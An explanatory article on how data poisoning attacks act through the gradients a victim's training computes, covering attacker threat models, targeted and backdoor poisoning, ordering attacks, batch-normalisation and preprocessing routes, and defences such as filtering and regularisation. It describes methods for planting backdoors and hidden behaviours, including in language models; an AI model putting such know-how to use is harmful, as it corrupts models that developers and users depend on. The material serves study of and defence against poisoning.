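# How poisoned training data acts through the gradients a victim computes

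## What the attacker controls and what the victim controls

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of the samples used to train a machine-learning model or adds new ones. The victim collects the data and trains a model on it in the ordinary way, and the trained model then behaves as the attacker wants. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later.

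The threat has grown as training on data from strangers has become common. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that a buyer of expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million or so captioned images. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the price at about $60.

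Such a buyer has no access to the victim's computers and cannot edit the model or run any part of its training. They can affect the model only through calculations that the victim carries out, which for neural networks are almost always gradient steps.

### How a model learns from its data

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage, and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Given an image x, it outputs f(x, θ). Each training image has a label y, here "safe" or "unsafe", and training adjusts θ until the outputs agree with the labels.

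The victim uses a loss L to measure how far the model's output for a sample is from the sample's label. The loss is large when the two are far apart and small when they match. Its gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign therefore lowers the loss. A sample's gradient is the gradient of the loss on that sample alone.

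Averaging sample gradients over a million images before every small adjustment would be slow. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of samples, averages their gradients, makes one adjustment and goes on to the next batch. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the update at step t in a form equivalent to this:

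θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (αₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ, θₜ₋₁), yᵢ), summing over the samples i in batch Bₜ

Here ∇L is the sample gradient, |Bₜ| is the number of samples in the batch, and αₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose the model has a single parameter, f(x, θ) = θx, with loss ½(θx − y)². At θ = 2, a sample with x = 1 and y = 3 has gradient (2 − 3) · 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of one, θ increases to 2.1, which moves the prediction from 2 to 2.1, closer to the target of 3. Training a large network repeats this operation many thousands of times with millions of parameters.

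An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. If the victim draws batches at random, the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the full dataset. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues stress in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that the gradient of any single batch can be far from that average. Popular variants of stochastic gradient descent, such as momentum and Adam, also use earlier gradients in each update.

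Of all the symbols in the update rule, the attacker can write to two, xᵢ and yᵢ, and only for some values of i.

### The attacker's powers

The first limit in any threat model, the list of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know, is the number of samples the attacker may poison. The poison share, λ, is the fraction of training samples that are poisoned. Geiping and colleagues usually keep λ below 1%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, they compromise a network by altering 0.1% of the images, or more than a thousand. Attacks meant to ruin a model altogether can need far more, and NIST warns that an attacker who only falsifies labels may have to change a large percentage of them.

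For some attacks, the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their share of the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models with both 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages cannot choose which pages a developer will collect and keep, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) treats the attacker's influence as indirect and probabilistic.

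Work on images also commonly limits the size of the change with a perturbation bound ε, the most by which any pixel of a poisoned image may differ from the original. Geiping and colleagues mostly use values of 8 or 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The bound is meant to keep the changes from being noticed by a person. In the luggage scenario, a human observer checks the entire training set, and the altered images have to pass a cursory look. Sosnin and colleagues also analyse an attacker without this limit, who may replace up to n samples with arbitrary points.

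An attacker who could write labels could easily poison the luggage scanner by adding a picture of the bag, marked "safe", to the training set and letting the victim train. A large network can fit almost any training data, so it would learn the false label along with the true ones. Much of the research therefore studies clean-label poisons, whose labels still look correct to a human. NIST gives a real example of this restriction in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus signatures determine its label. The luggage attacker likewise may retouch some training images slightly, but the human observer then gives each of those images its proper label.

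Papers that give the attacker the same kind of control can make completely different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the learning rate, the initial parameters and the order of the samples, but who can act only by changing data within the permitted limits. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) also let the attacker manipulate only training data, but they allow no access to the victim's procedure, architecture, optimiser or trained model. Sosnin and colleagues assume so much knowledge because they want a guarantee. They compute the worst result that any permitted change of data could cause, and a guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also covers one who knows less. So far they have managed the exact calculation only for small, linear models. Wang and colleagues build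 an attack, and an attack is more alarming when it requires less knowledge and access.

Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker between these extremes, who knows the architecture but little else about the training. An attacker who doesn't know even the architecture can train or download a surrogate model, design the poisons against it, and hope they also work on the victim's model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over a hundred papers, reports that most poisoning attacks without full knowledge of the victim's system have relied on surrogates.

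Attackers also differ in what they know about the data they have not poisoned. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who know the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure from those who know all of these except the test data, and from those who know only the training data. It finds that existing attacks by the last group are weak and often ineffective against deep networks. The method of Geiping and colleagues reduces the luggage attacker's need for the other training data, because it works from the poisoned images and one set of trained parameters. But the attacker still needs a picture of the bag in advance. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack built around specific test inputs should not be expected to work on others, even of the same class.

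### What stays with the victim

The victim chooses the architecture and the loss, draws the initial parameters (usually at random), sets the optimiser and learning rate, divides the data into batches, and decides when to stop. Most victims who train on images also use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or mirrors each picture before each use, so the network rarely trains on the exact pixels the attacker prepared.

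These choices can weaken an attack even when the victim doesn't intend them as a defence. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with ε = 16. The poisons succeeded every time when the victim used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time with ordinary augmentation. Although the attacker could not turn augmentation off, simulating random shifts and crops while designing the poisons brought the success rate back up to about 91%.

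The attacker's knowledge of the random elements of training also differs. The luggage attacker does not know the initial parameters or the batches, so one set of poisoned images has to work for any the victim draws. Geiping and colleagues tested each set on eight newly initialised networks. Sosnin and colleagues instead fix the initial parameters and the batches, and assume the attacker knows both. Each poisoned sample must occupy the same place in the same batch as the sample it replaces. Their guarantees therefore apply to one random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, and a different shuffle would need a new calculation.

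### The attack as two nested problems

The attacker's aim can be expressed as a loss, a function of the trained parameters that is low when the attacker has what they want. For the luggage scanner, this attacker's loss is the ordinary loss on the image of the attacker's bag with the label "safe". The victim never computes it because the training set doesn't contain that image with that label.

Write Δᵢ for the change to training image i, with every entry of Δᵢ between −ε and ε for poisoned images and Δᵢ = 0 for the rest. The problem that Geiping and colleagues pose is then:

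choose Δ to minimise L_attacker(θ(Δ)),

where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ) over all N training samples

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. The victim solves the second line, minimising the training loss on whatever data they have. The attacker solves the first, but can change θ only by changing the data used in the second.

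The second line idealises the victim somewhat. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and a deep network usually has many parameter settings that fit its data about equally well, so the data alone do not determine which parameters the victim ends up with. Sosnin and colleagues instead write θ = M(D), where D is the poisoned dataset and M is the entire training procedure, including its starting point, batch order and settings. Their attacker looks for the permitted D whose resulting parameters best serve the attacker's objective. This is closer to how training actually runs, but the attacker's task is hard because they must work out how a slightly brighter pixel will alter the parameters after thousands of updates. Geiping and colleagues consider it intractable to calculate this directly through the whole of training for deep networks, and practical attacks approximate it.

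### What attackers want

The attacker's loss depends on the attacker's goal, and most of the literature deals with three goals. One is to lower the model's overall accuracy, for example so that a luggage scanner makes mistakes on all kinds of bags and its owner has to abandon it. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and other papers call it untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning. Anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will usually notice the attack.

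A targeted attack changes the output for one or a handful of chosen inputs without changing the output for other inputs. The owner of the bag wants this kind of attack, in which the scanner does well on its validation data and works properly in service until that bag arrives. Geiping and colleagues used photographs as the chosen inputs in their experiments, such as a photograph of an otter that the poisoned network classifies as a dog.

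In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a pattern called a trigger into the poisoned samples, and the model learns to respond to it. The attacker can then add the trigger to any input. For example, a sticker could make the scanner pass every bag that carries it. The attacker does not need to know in advance which bags they will want to get through, but they must be able to alter the input at test time. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

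Privacy is a newer target of poisoning; in 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no attack aimed at it. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) examines whether a small set of planted samples can make a language model leak other people's training data to an attacker who only queries it.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

In training from scratch, the victim starts with random parameters, and everything the network learns comes from the victim's dataset. In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a trained model and adapts it with a smaller dataset. Cinà and colleagues describe a version in which the victim keeps unchanged the part of the model that turns an image into a list of features, and trains only a classifier on top. Many practitioners also use the term "fine-tuning" for adjusting every parameter of the downloaded model.

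Fine-tuning is easier to attack than training from scratch. If the features stay fixed and the model is public, the attacker can compute exactly where a poisoned image will lie in feature space and place it next to the image of their bag. When the victim trains from scratch, no features exist at the start, and the poisoned images help form the ones that emerge. Geiping and colleagues report that attacks designed for nearly fixed features become much less effective when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. Their luggage attacker works in this harder setting with clean labels.

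### Attacks that need more than data

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, argue that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker controls training, because trusted providers guard the process closely, whereas tampering with data can be as simple as contributing to a crowdsourced collection. Several related attacks require more than the ability to tamper with data. An attacker who can change the training code, or whom the victim pays to do the training, can rewrite the loss. One who can edit the weights (parameters) can change the model without a training step, and *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) studies such tampering in models that victims later fine-tune. An attacker who controls batch order can do damage without altering any sample. Shumailov and colleagues cut a network's test accuracy from about 90% to about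 30% or less by regrouping clean CIFAR-10 images. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server, a dishonest participant can send any gradient, even one that no data would produce.

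## How a poisoned sample changes one training step, and then the run

A data poisoner supplies samples and relies on the victim to compute the gradients, whereas a dishonest participant in federated learning can submit gradients directly. It is easy to write down exactly how the poisoned samples change a single step, but much harder to predict how they change the finished model, because each step changes the parameters at which the victim computes every later gradient.

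### One step

The clean gradient, g_clean, is the average sample gradient over the untouched samples, and the poison gradient, g_poison, is the same average over the poisoned ones. If the victim uses the whole dataset for a step, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · [(1 − λ) · g_clean + λ · g_poison]

where λ is the poison share and η is the learning rate at that step. For a step on a smaller batch, the batch's own share of poisons takes the place of λ, and it varies a good deal. With λ = 1% and 128 samples in a batch, more than a quarter of the batches contain no poison at all.

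The attacker cares about how the step changes the attacker's loss, whose gradient is g_attacker. Over a small step, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient times the distance moved, added up over all the parameters. Substituting the update gives

change in attacker's loss ≈ −η · [(1 − λ) · ⟨g_attacker, g_clean⟩ + λ · ⟨g_attacker, g_poison⟩]

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If the clean samples oppose the attacker and the poisons help, the attacker's loss falls only when

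λ / (1 − λ) > −⟨g_attacker, g_clean⟩ / ⟨g_attacker, g_poison⟩

The left-hand side is the poison ratio, the number of poisoned samples per clean one. An attacker who can insert only a few poisoned samples therefore needs their gradients to be large and point closely in the direction the attacker wants, or needs a target for which the clean data provide little training signal.

In *TraceGuard*, a method for filtering poisons out of image-text data, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for the total effect of a poison set. The formula multiplies the poison share by a sum of inner products, then adds a remainder for approximation error and interactions between samples. Its signs are reversed because their objective rises as the attack succeeds. They stress that g_poison is an average, so poison gradients that point in different directions largely cancel out.

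For a linear layer, the inner product of two samples' gradients equals the inner product of their inputs to the layer times the inner product of their loss gradients at its output. Two samples with similar inputs therefore reinforce each other if they push the output in the same direction and oppose each other if they push it in opposite directions. If the inner product of their inputs is zero, neither sample's gradient helps or hinders the other through that layer.

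### A worked example

Logistic regression is a classifier with a single linear layer. It gives an input x the score w · x, where w is the list of parameters, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss on a sample with label y is log(1 + exp(−y w · x)). Its gradient is −y · x multiplied by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong label.

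Suppose the victim has reached w = (1, 0). Every clean sample is the point (2, 0) with label +1, every poison is the point (0, 2) with label −1, and the attacker wants the model to give (1, 1) the label −1. The three gradients are then:

- clean gradient: about (−0.238, 0)
- poison gradient: (0, 1)
- gradient of the attacker's loss: about (0.731, 0.731)

The attacker's gradient has an inner product of −0.174 with the clean gradient and 0.731 with the poison gradient. The break-even poison ratio is therefore 0.174 / 0.731, or about 0.238, which is a poison share of about 19%. At λ = 10% and η = 1, the step moves w to about (1.215, −0.1), and the attacker's loss rises from 1.313 to 1.398. At λ = 25%, the step moves w to about (1.179, −0.25), and the loss falls from 1.313 to 1.262. The first-order formula gives 1.261, so it is accurate here even though η = 1 is not a small learning rate.

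A poison that fails to lower the attacker's loss may still limit how much it rises. Without any poison, the same step would have raised the loss to 1.493. The 10% of poisons prevented more than half of that rise.

A step can also be too long. The attacker's loss may fall at first along the direction of the update and then rise again before the step ends. Geiping and colleagues give a condition on the learning rate that rules this out. In the form that follows from the standard bound for gradient descent, it is

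η < 2 · cos φ · ‖g_attacker‖ / (K · ‖g_train‖)

g_train is the full training gradient, φ is the angle between it and g_attacker, the double bars denote length, and K limits how quickly g_attacker can change as the parameters move. Their paper prints the ratio of the two lengths inverted, which cannot be right because a longer training gradient makes overshooting more likely. The condition can hold only if cos φ is positive, so the full training gradient must point partly in the attacker's direction.

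### From one step to many

In the logistic example, the clean samples affect only the first entry of w and the poisons only the second, so each entry can be worked out separately through the whole run. The table gives the attacker's loss when the victim trains on the whole dataset at every step with η = 1. The loss starts at 1.313.

| Poison share | After one step | Limit after very many steps |
|---|---|---|
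| 0% | 1.493 | grows without bound |
| 10% | 1.398 | 1.386 |
| 25% | 1.262 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 1.050 | 0.693 |

At a poison share of 10%, the attacker's loss rises for about eight steps, to 1.488, and then drifts down. At 15%, the first step raises the loss, but the full run lowers it to about 1.22. The effect of a single step therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome of the run. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the model gives (1, 1) the label −1 only if the loss falls below 0.693, which requires a poison share of more than half. At 25%, the loss falls at every step, but the attack still fails. Real attacks on deep networks succeed with far smaller shares, but those networks have millions of parameters, and their clean data rarely counteract the poison as directly as they do here.

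The poisons gain influence relative to the clean samples during the run because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model learns that sample. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, which goes to zero as the fit improves. The model fit the clean samples fairly well from the start, and their gradients soon became small. The poison gradient also shrinks. At a poison share of 25%, its length falls from 1 to about 0.39 after four steps and to about 0.02 after a hundred. By then the poisons hardly move the model, but the change they have already made to w remains.

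Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured clean and poison gradients throughout training on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. In one experiment they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean ones. The cosine of the angle between the poison and clean gradients was below zero during training, so the clean samples were partly undoing what the poisons did. The poison gradients were also longer than the clean ones, and by a wider margin when the researchers retrained a network that had already learned the clean images, because its clean gradients were already small.

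Their other experiment shows saturation. They put a small white square in the corner of some images, labelled those images "coat", added them as 1% of the data, and retrained the network for 20 epochs. At first the poison gradient was much longer than the clean one. By the end, the ratio of their lengths and the cosine between them were both close to zero. The network had learned to associate the square with coats, and this conflicted little with what it had already learned. Anyone who looked for unusual gradients only at the end of such a run could easily miss a poison that had already worked.

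In Geiping and colleagues' attack on single images, the gradients from clean data oppose the attacker's gradient for longer. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the batch gradients during training. Without poisons, the cosine was positive early on and later turned negative, but in the poisoned run it stayed positive throughout.

### How long one contribution lasts

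The gradient of a sample at one step moves the parameters once, and every later step then starts from a slightly different place. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, follow this displacement to the end of training. If the victim had left a sample out of step s, the loss on some test input would have changed by approximately

ηₛ · g_testᵀ · [(I − ηH) for each later step, multiplied together] · g_sample

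Here g_sample is the sample's gradient at step s, g_test is the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters, I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the loss on the later batch. With a single parameter and positive curvature h, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, a little less than one, so the displacement slowly shrinks. In a direction where later batches have no curvature, the displacement persists. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in neural networks, the displacement grows.

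Later samples that teach the same thing also reduce the importance of earlier ones. Suppose the victim in the logistic example, with a poison share of 25%, skips the poisons at the first step only. The second entry of w is then 0.25 behind where it would otherwise have been after one step, 0.19 behind after two and 0.15 behind after three. The gap shrinks because the model fits the remaining poisons less well, so their gradients are larger. Wang and colleagues make the same point about language models: an early text on quantum computing affects the finished model less if many similar texts follow, and more if it remains one of only a few. When a poisoner repeats a sample, each additional copy therefore adds less than the one before, but the attack also depends less on any one copy.

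Timing also matters, particularly because large language models often go through their data only once. Wang and colleagues estimated the average influence of each training batch on a language model with 410 million parameters. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for most of the run, and then rose gradually towards the end. Selecting useful data only during the opening period, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout. The formula accounts for the rise at the end, since the last contributions have few later steps to shrink them. The early peak fits the idea that the first steps help determine which features the network forms. These experiments used ordinary text, so they suggest when a poison might have the most effect but don't measure that effect.

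A sample's influence may even change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a small experiment in which removing one item, "dog", for a limited stretch of training affected what the network learned about "cat". Removing it around time 3,000 in the run had the opposite effect to removing it around time 6,000.

### What the optimiser does to the poison's contribution

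The split into clean and poison parts is exact for plain gradient descent. Common variants change the split in different ways, and victims can also clip gradients, which means limiting their length before applying them.

Momentum spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. In the form that Shumailov and colleagues give, the optimiser keeps a velocity, multiplies it at each step by a number μ below one, adds the new gradient step, and moves the parameters by the result. A poison gradient moves the parameters by its usual amount at first, by μ times that amount at the next step, by μ² times it at the one after, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − μ) times the original step, or ten times with μ = 0.9. Poisons therefore keep moving the model during later batches that contain no poisons. Momentum has the same effect on clean gradients, so by itself it doesn't give either kind an advantage.

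Adam can favour either the clean or the poison gradients. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The clean and poison gradients still add in the numerator, but they share a denominator, so the update is no longer the sum of separate clean and poison updates. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by almost exactly η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the logistic example, this changes w from (1, 0) to (1 + η, −η), so the score of (1, 1) stays at 1 and the attacker's loss doesn't change, whether the poison share is 1% or 25%. Compared with plain gradient descent, this helps the attacker at small shares and hurts at large ones.

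The same arithmetic applies later in training to a parameter that only the poisons affect. If one batch in a hundred produces a gradient for that parameter, and the gradient is always the same, plain gradient descent moves the parameter on average a hundredth as fast as if every batch did. Adam moves it about a tenth as fast, because it divides the average gradient, which is a hundredth as large, by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is a tenth as large. But if clean samples produce large, erratic gradients for the same parameter, they enlarge the divisor and reduce the poison's effect. Which case is more common depends on the network and the data.

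Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a sample's contribution fades unless later samples renew it, whether the sample is clean or poisoned. Decay also keeps the gradients of fitted poisons from vanishing completely. In the logistic example, it would shrink the second entry of w until the poison gradient was large enough to balance the decay. Neither momentum nor weight decay is much of a defence in practice. Geiping and colleagues trained their victim models with both, and with a learning rate that dropped during training, and the poisons still worked.

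### The same samples in another order

The order of samples matters in plain gradient descent because each sample's gradient depends on the current parameters, which depend on the samples that came before. If the gradients were fixed, their sum would be the same in any order. For example, suppose the earlier one-parameter model θx again starts at θ = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, but now has a second sample with x = 1 and y = 0 besides the one with x = 1 and y = 3. Training on the sample with y = 3 and then on the one with y = 0 gives θ = 1.89, while the reverse order gives 1.92. Each order ends closer than the other to the value that its last sample favours.

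Shumailov and colleagues calculate how far the parameters move over a whole epoch. The total movement is −η times the sum of all the batch gradients at the starting point, which is the same in any order, plus a correction proportional to η² that multiplies the curvature of each batch's loss by the gradients of the batches before it. Batch order affects only this correction and still smaller terms. It hardly matters with a tiny learning rate and few steps, but it can matter with realistic learning rates and thousands of batches.

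Their attacker controls the software that feeds data to the victim. During the first epoch, the attacker records the data and trains a small surrogate model alongside the victim's. From then on, the attacker sorts the samples by their loss on the surrogate, for example from low to high, so that each batch contains images of similar difficulty. Most of the damage comes from this regrouping. Shumailov and colleagues report accuracies of about 30% for it on CIFAR-10, but these are the best of each run, and the networks reached them in the first epoch, before the regrouping began. Afterwards the networks did little better than guessing. Even in a regression with two parameters, sorting the data by error kept the parameters swinging around the right answer instead of settling.

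The evidence is weaker for order alone. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. But in these runs the network saw the same batches, with the same random crops and rotations, in every epoch. When the victim drew new batches and new crops each time, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Part of the larger drop may therefore be ordinary overfitting to images that never varied, since the networks got over 99% of their training images right. Regrouping still cut accuracy to about 35% or lower with fresh data in each epoch.

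Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor without showing the network its trigger. They computed the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, drew 300 random sets of ordinary images, and trained on the set whose gradient came closest. After ten such batches, the network gave the attacker's label to 91% of test images with a trigger that spanned the whole picture, compared with more than 99% when the training images contained the trigger. A trigger of nine white lines worked only 34% of the time. The attacker chooses which images the network sees as well as their order, and needed access to the victim's model to reach 91%. The result is still good evidence that the gradient determines what the network learns, since no training image contained the trigger.

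Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, combined an ordering attack with ordinary poisoning. They targeted rectified linear units, which output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every sample, it stops learning, and the clean data can't repair it through the unit's own gradient. To push units towards that state, the researchers tried thousands of handwritten digits for each position at the start of training and chose the one that most reduced the sum of a layer's weights. Putting 100 chosen digits ahead of the other 59,900 lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%, an effect the researchers call modest.

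They then took a network they had driven into such a harmful state and made synthetic images whose gradients matched reference gradients computed at that network's parameters. Adding 200 of these images with a single label to the 60,000 clean ones cut accuracy to 86–88% in most cases, even though the victim started from its own initial parameters and shuffled the data. In some cases the network recovered within the five epochs. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once. If the result replicates, an attacker who can't choose the order of the data can do more damage with a few hundred added images than their ordering attack did with control of the first hundred.

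## Whether gradients are the only route from data to model

Splitting each update into a clean part and a poison part accounts for everything the poisons do only if the victim uses the data for nothing except gradients. The argument that this is so has two premises and a conclusion:

- The victim fixes the training procedure before seeing the data.
- The procedure reads the data only to compute gradients.
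- Therefore the data can affect the model only through gradients.

Many victims also use their data to scale the inputs, discard samples or decide when to stop training, so gradients are not their only route from data to model. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, make the weaker assumption that poisons affect the attacker's objective only through what the victim learns. They note that what the victim learns could include training settings as well as parameters, but they study only the parameters.

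Suppose the victim records the gradient at every step, then restarts from the same initial parameters and applies the recorded gradients without looking at the data, using settings fixed in advance. If this replay reproduces everything the finished model needs to make predictions, the data acted only through gradients. Otherwise, the data also reached the model in some other way.

### Batch normalisation

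Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) on a steady scale. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes how such a layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's activations over a batch, subtracts μ, divides by σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The victim trains the scale and shift by gradient descent but computes μ and σ directly from the data. The layer usually also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which the network uses at test time, when it may have only one image to classify.

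Replaying the gradients would restore batch normalization's learned scale and shift but not its running averages. Poisons therefore change part of the finished model without any gradient, and would do so even with a learning rate of zero.

The size of this effect depends on how unusual the poisons' activations are. Suppose the clean activations in a channel have mean 0 and variance 1, and the poisons, 1% of the data, all produce an activation of 10. The overall mean becomes 0.1 and the variance 1.98, so the layer shrinks the differences between clean inputs by 29%. If the poisons instead average 1 and vary as much as the clean samples, the standard deviation rises by only 0.5%. Slightly altered images would therefore have little effect by this route unless they pushed an activation far outside its usual range.

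Stored statistics can greatly affect a network's accuracy even when its parameters stay the same. In an experiment in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), a network classified 7% of handwritten digits correctly after an attacker had altered the test images to fool it. Replacing the stored statistics with ones computed from a batch of altered images raised accuracy to 69% without retraining. The experiment did not involve poisoned training data, so it doesn't measure how far a poisoner could move the stored values.

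Batch normalisation also lets a poison change the gradients of clean samples. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the normalised activations of two samples in a batch of m, raising sample j's original activation by a small amount changes zᵢ by that amount times

−(1 + zᵢzⱼ) / (mσ)

The effect is largest when both activations lie far from the mean on the same side. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses this dependence to attack models that keep adapting to their inputs after deployment. The attacker alters some inputs in a batch to change the model's predictions for others. During training, a poison likewise changes the activations of the clean images in its batch, and so their gradients. The replay would reproduce this effect because the recorded gradients already contain it, but g_clean now depends on the poisons in the batch.

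To defend models in the same test-time setting, *MedBN* (2024) proposes centring activations on their median instead of their mean. In the example with activations of 10, the median hardly moves, but the method's default version still averages the squared deviations, so the inflated spread remains. *MedBN* also considers using the median of the deviations, which would remove most of the inflation. Most language models avoid the problem because they use layer normalisation or a close variant, which computes its statistics within each sample and stores none.

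### Preparing the data

Victims often rescale each input feature before training, using its mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset. A single sample can distort these statistics if nothing limits its values. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over 9,999 clean samples, and an attacker adds one sample with the value 1,000. The standard deviation becomes about 10, so rescaling shrinks the clean values about tenfold.

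This changes later gradients too. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value, so making the feature ten times smaller also makes the initial gradient ten times smaller. The weight also has to grow ten times larger to have the same effect on the output. Plain gradient descent therefore learns to use the feature about a hundred times more slowly, and training may stop before it has learned much. The replay would recover the weights but not the constants, which the victim still needs to rescale new inputs. Pixel values have fixed limits, so this attack is much weaker on images.

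A tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces that a language model processes, can be vulnerable to a similar attack. Developers commonly build one by counting which sequences of characters occur together most often. An attacker who repeats a rare string often enough in the text used for counting might give that string its own token. Each token has its own list of input parameters, and if clean text never contains the string, the clean gradient for those parameters is zero unless the model also uses them for output. Training on clean text would then do less to counteract the response to the string that the model learns from the poisons. The attack fails if the developer downloads a finished tokeniser.

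Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated samples, can let a poison affect the model even if the victim never trains on it. If the software deletes every member of a group of near-copies, an attacker can submit a near-copy of a clean sample to get both removed. The poison then contributes no gradient, but it has removed the clean sample's gradient from training. If the software keeps one copy from each group, the attacker instead wants it to keep the poison.

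Filters meant to catch poisons can also remove clean samples. TRIM, a defence for regression models, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the samples with the smallest errors. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give an artificial example in which the attacker only limits how extreme the poisons are. TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisons, and its fitted line was further from the clean one than a line fitted with no defence. In another example, they gave TRIM the number of poisons, but it still missed some once the poison share passed about 24%. They suggest that with so many poisons the fitted model moves towards them, until the clean points' errors are at least as large as the poisons'.

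In attacks on four real datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, most of the defences tested made the linear model's errors larger than using no defence when the attack gave most weight to avoiding detection. Such attacks do less damage to begin with, so a filter that discards good data can easily add more error than it removes. With both filters and deduplication, the poisons still affect the trained parameters through gradients, partly by causing clean samples to be removed so that their gradients no longer contribute to training.

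### Settings chosen on validation data

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, are settings the victim chooses rather than learns by ordinary gradient steps. A common way to choose them is to train several models with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which consists of samples held back from training.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) tested victims that choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, while under attack. The victims trained logistic regression models and small neural networks to separate pairs of image classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each victim had 5,000 training samples, of which the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%), and 500 or 1,000 clean validation samples. The attacker knew everything about the victim's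 setup and optimised the poisons to raise the validation loss, while the victim adjusted the penalty to lower it. The researchers repeated each test with ten random splits of the data.

The chosen penalty grew with the poison share and then levelled off. Test error rose only moderately with this penalty, but sharply with no penalty. For logistic regression, it also rose sharply when the victim kept the penalty that suited clean data. A large fixed penalty protected the model too, but made it less accurate without an attack. In the networks, the chosen penalties generally grew faster in the later layers than in the first, which may mean that the attack mainly changes the later layers.

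In an earlier, smaller version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 512 samples to tell dogs from fish, with 171 clean validation samples. With a very weak fixed penalty, test error reached 12% at a poison share of 16.6%. When the victim learned the penalties, the error rose moderately and levelled off at a poison share of about 10%.

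In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), the same researchers advise anyone who trains on untrusted data to readjust hyperparameters regularly. But all three papers assume clean validation data, and the advice could backfire without it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation, which splits one dataset into training and validation parts in several ways, would put poisons in both parts.

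If the validation data is clean, the poisons affect the penalty only by changing the models the victim tries out, and they change those models through gradients. Replaying the final run with a penalty fixed in advance would still give a different model, because the victim used the earlier runs in choosing the penalty.

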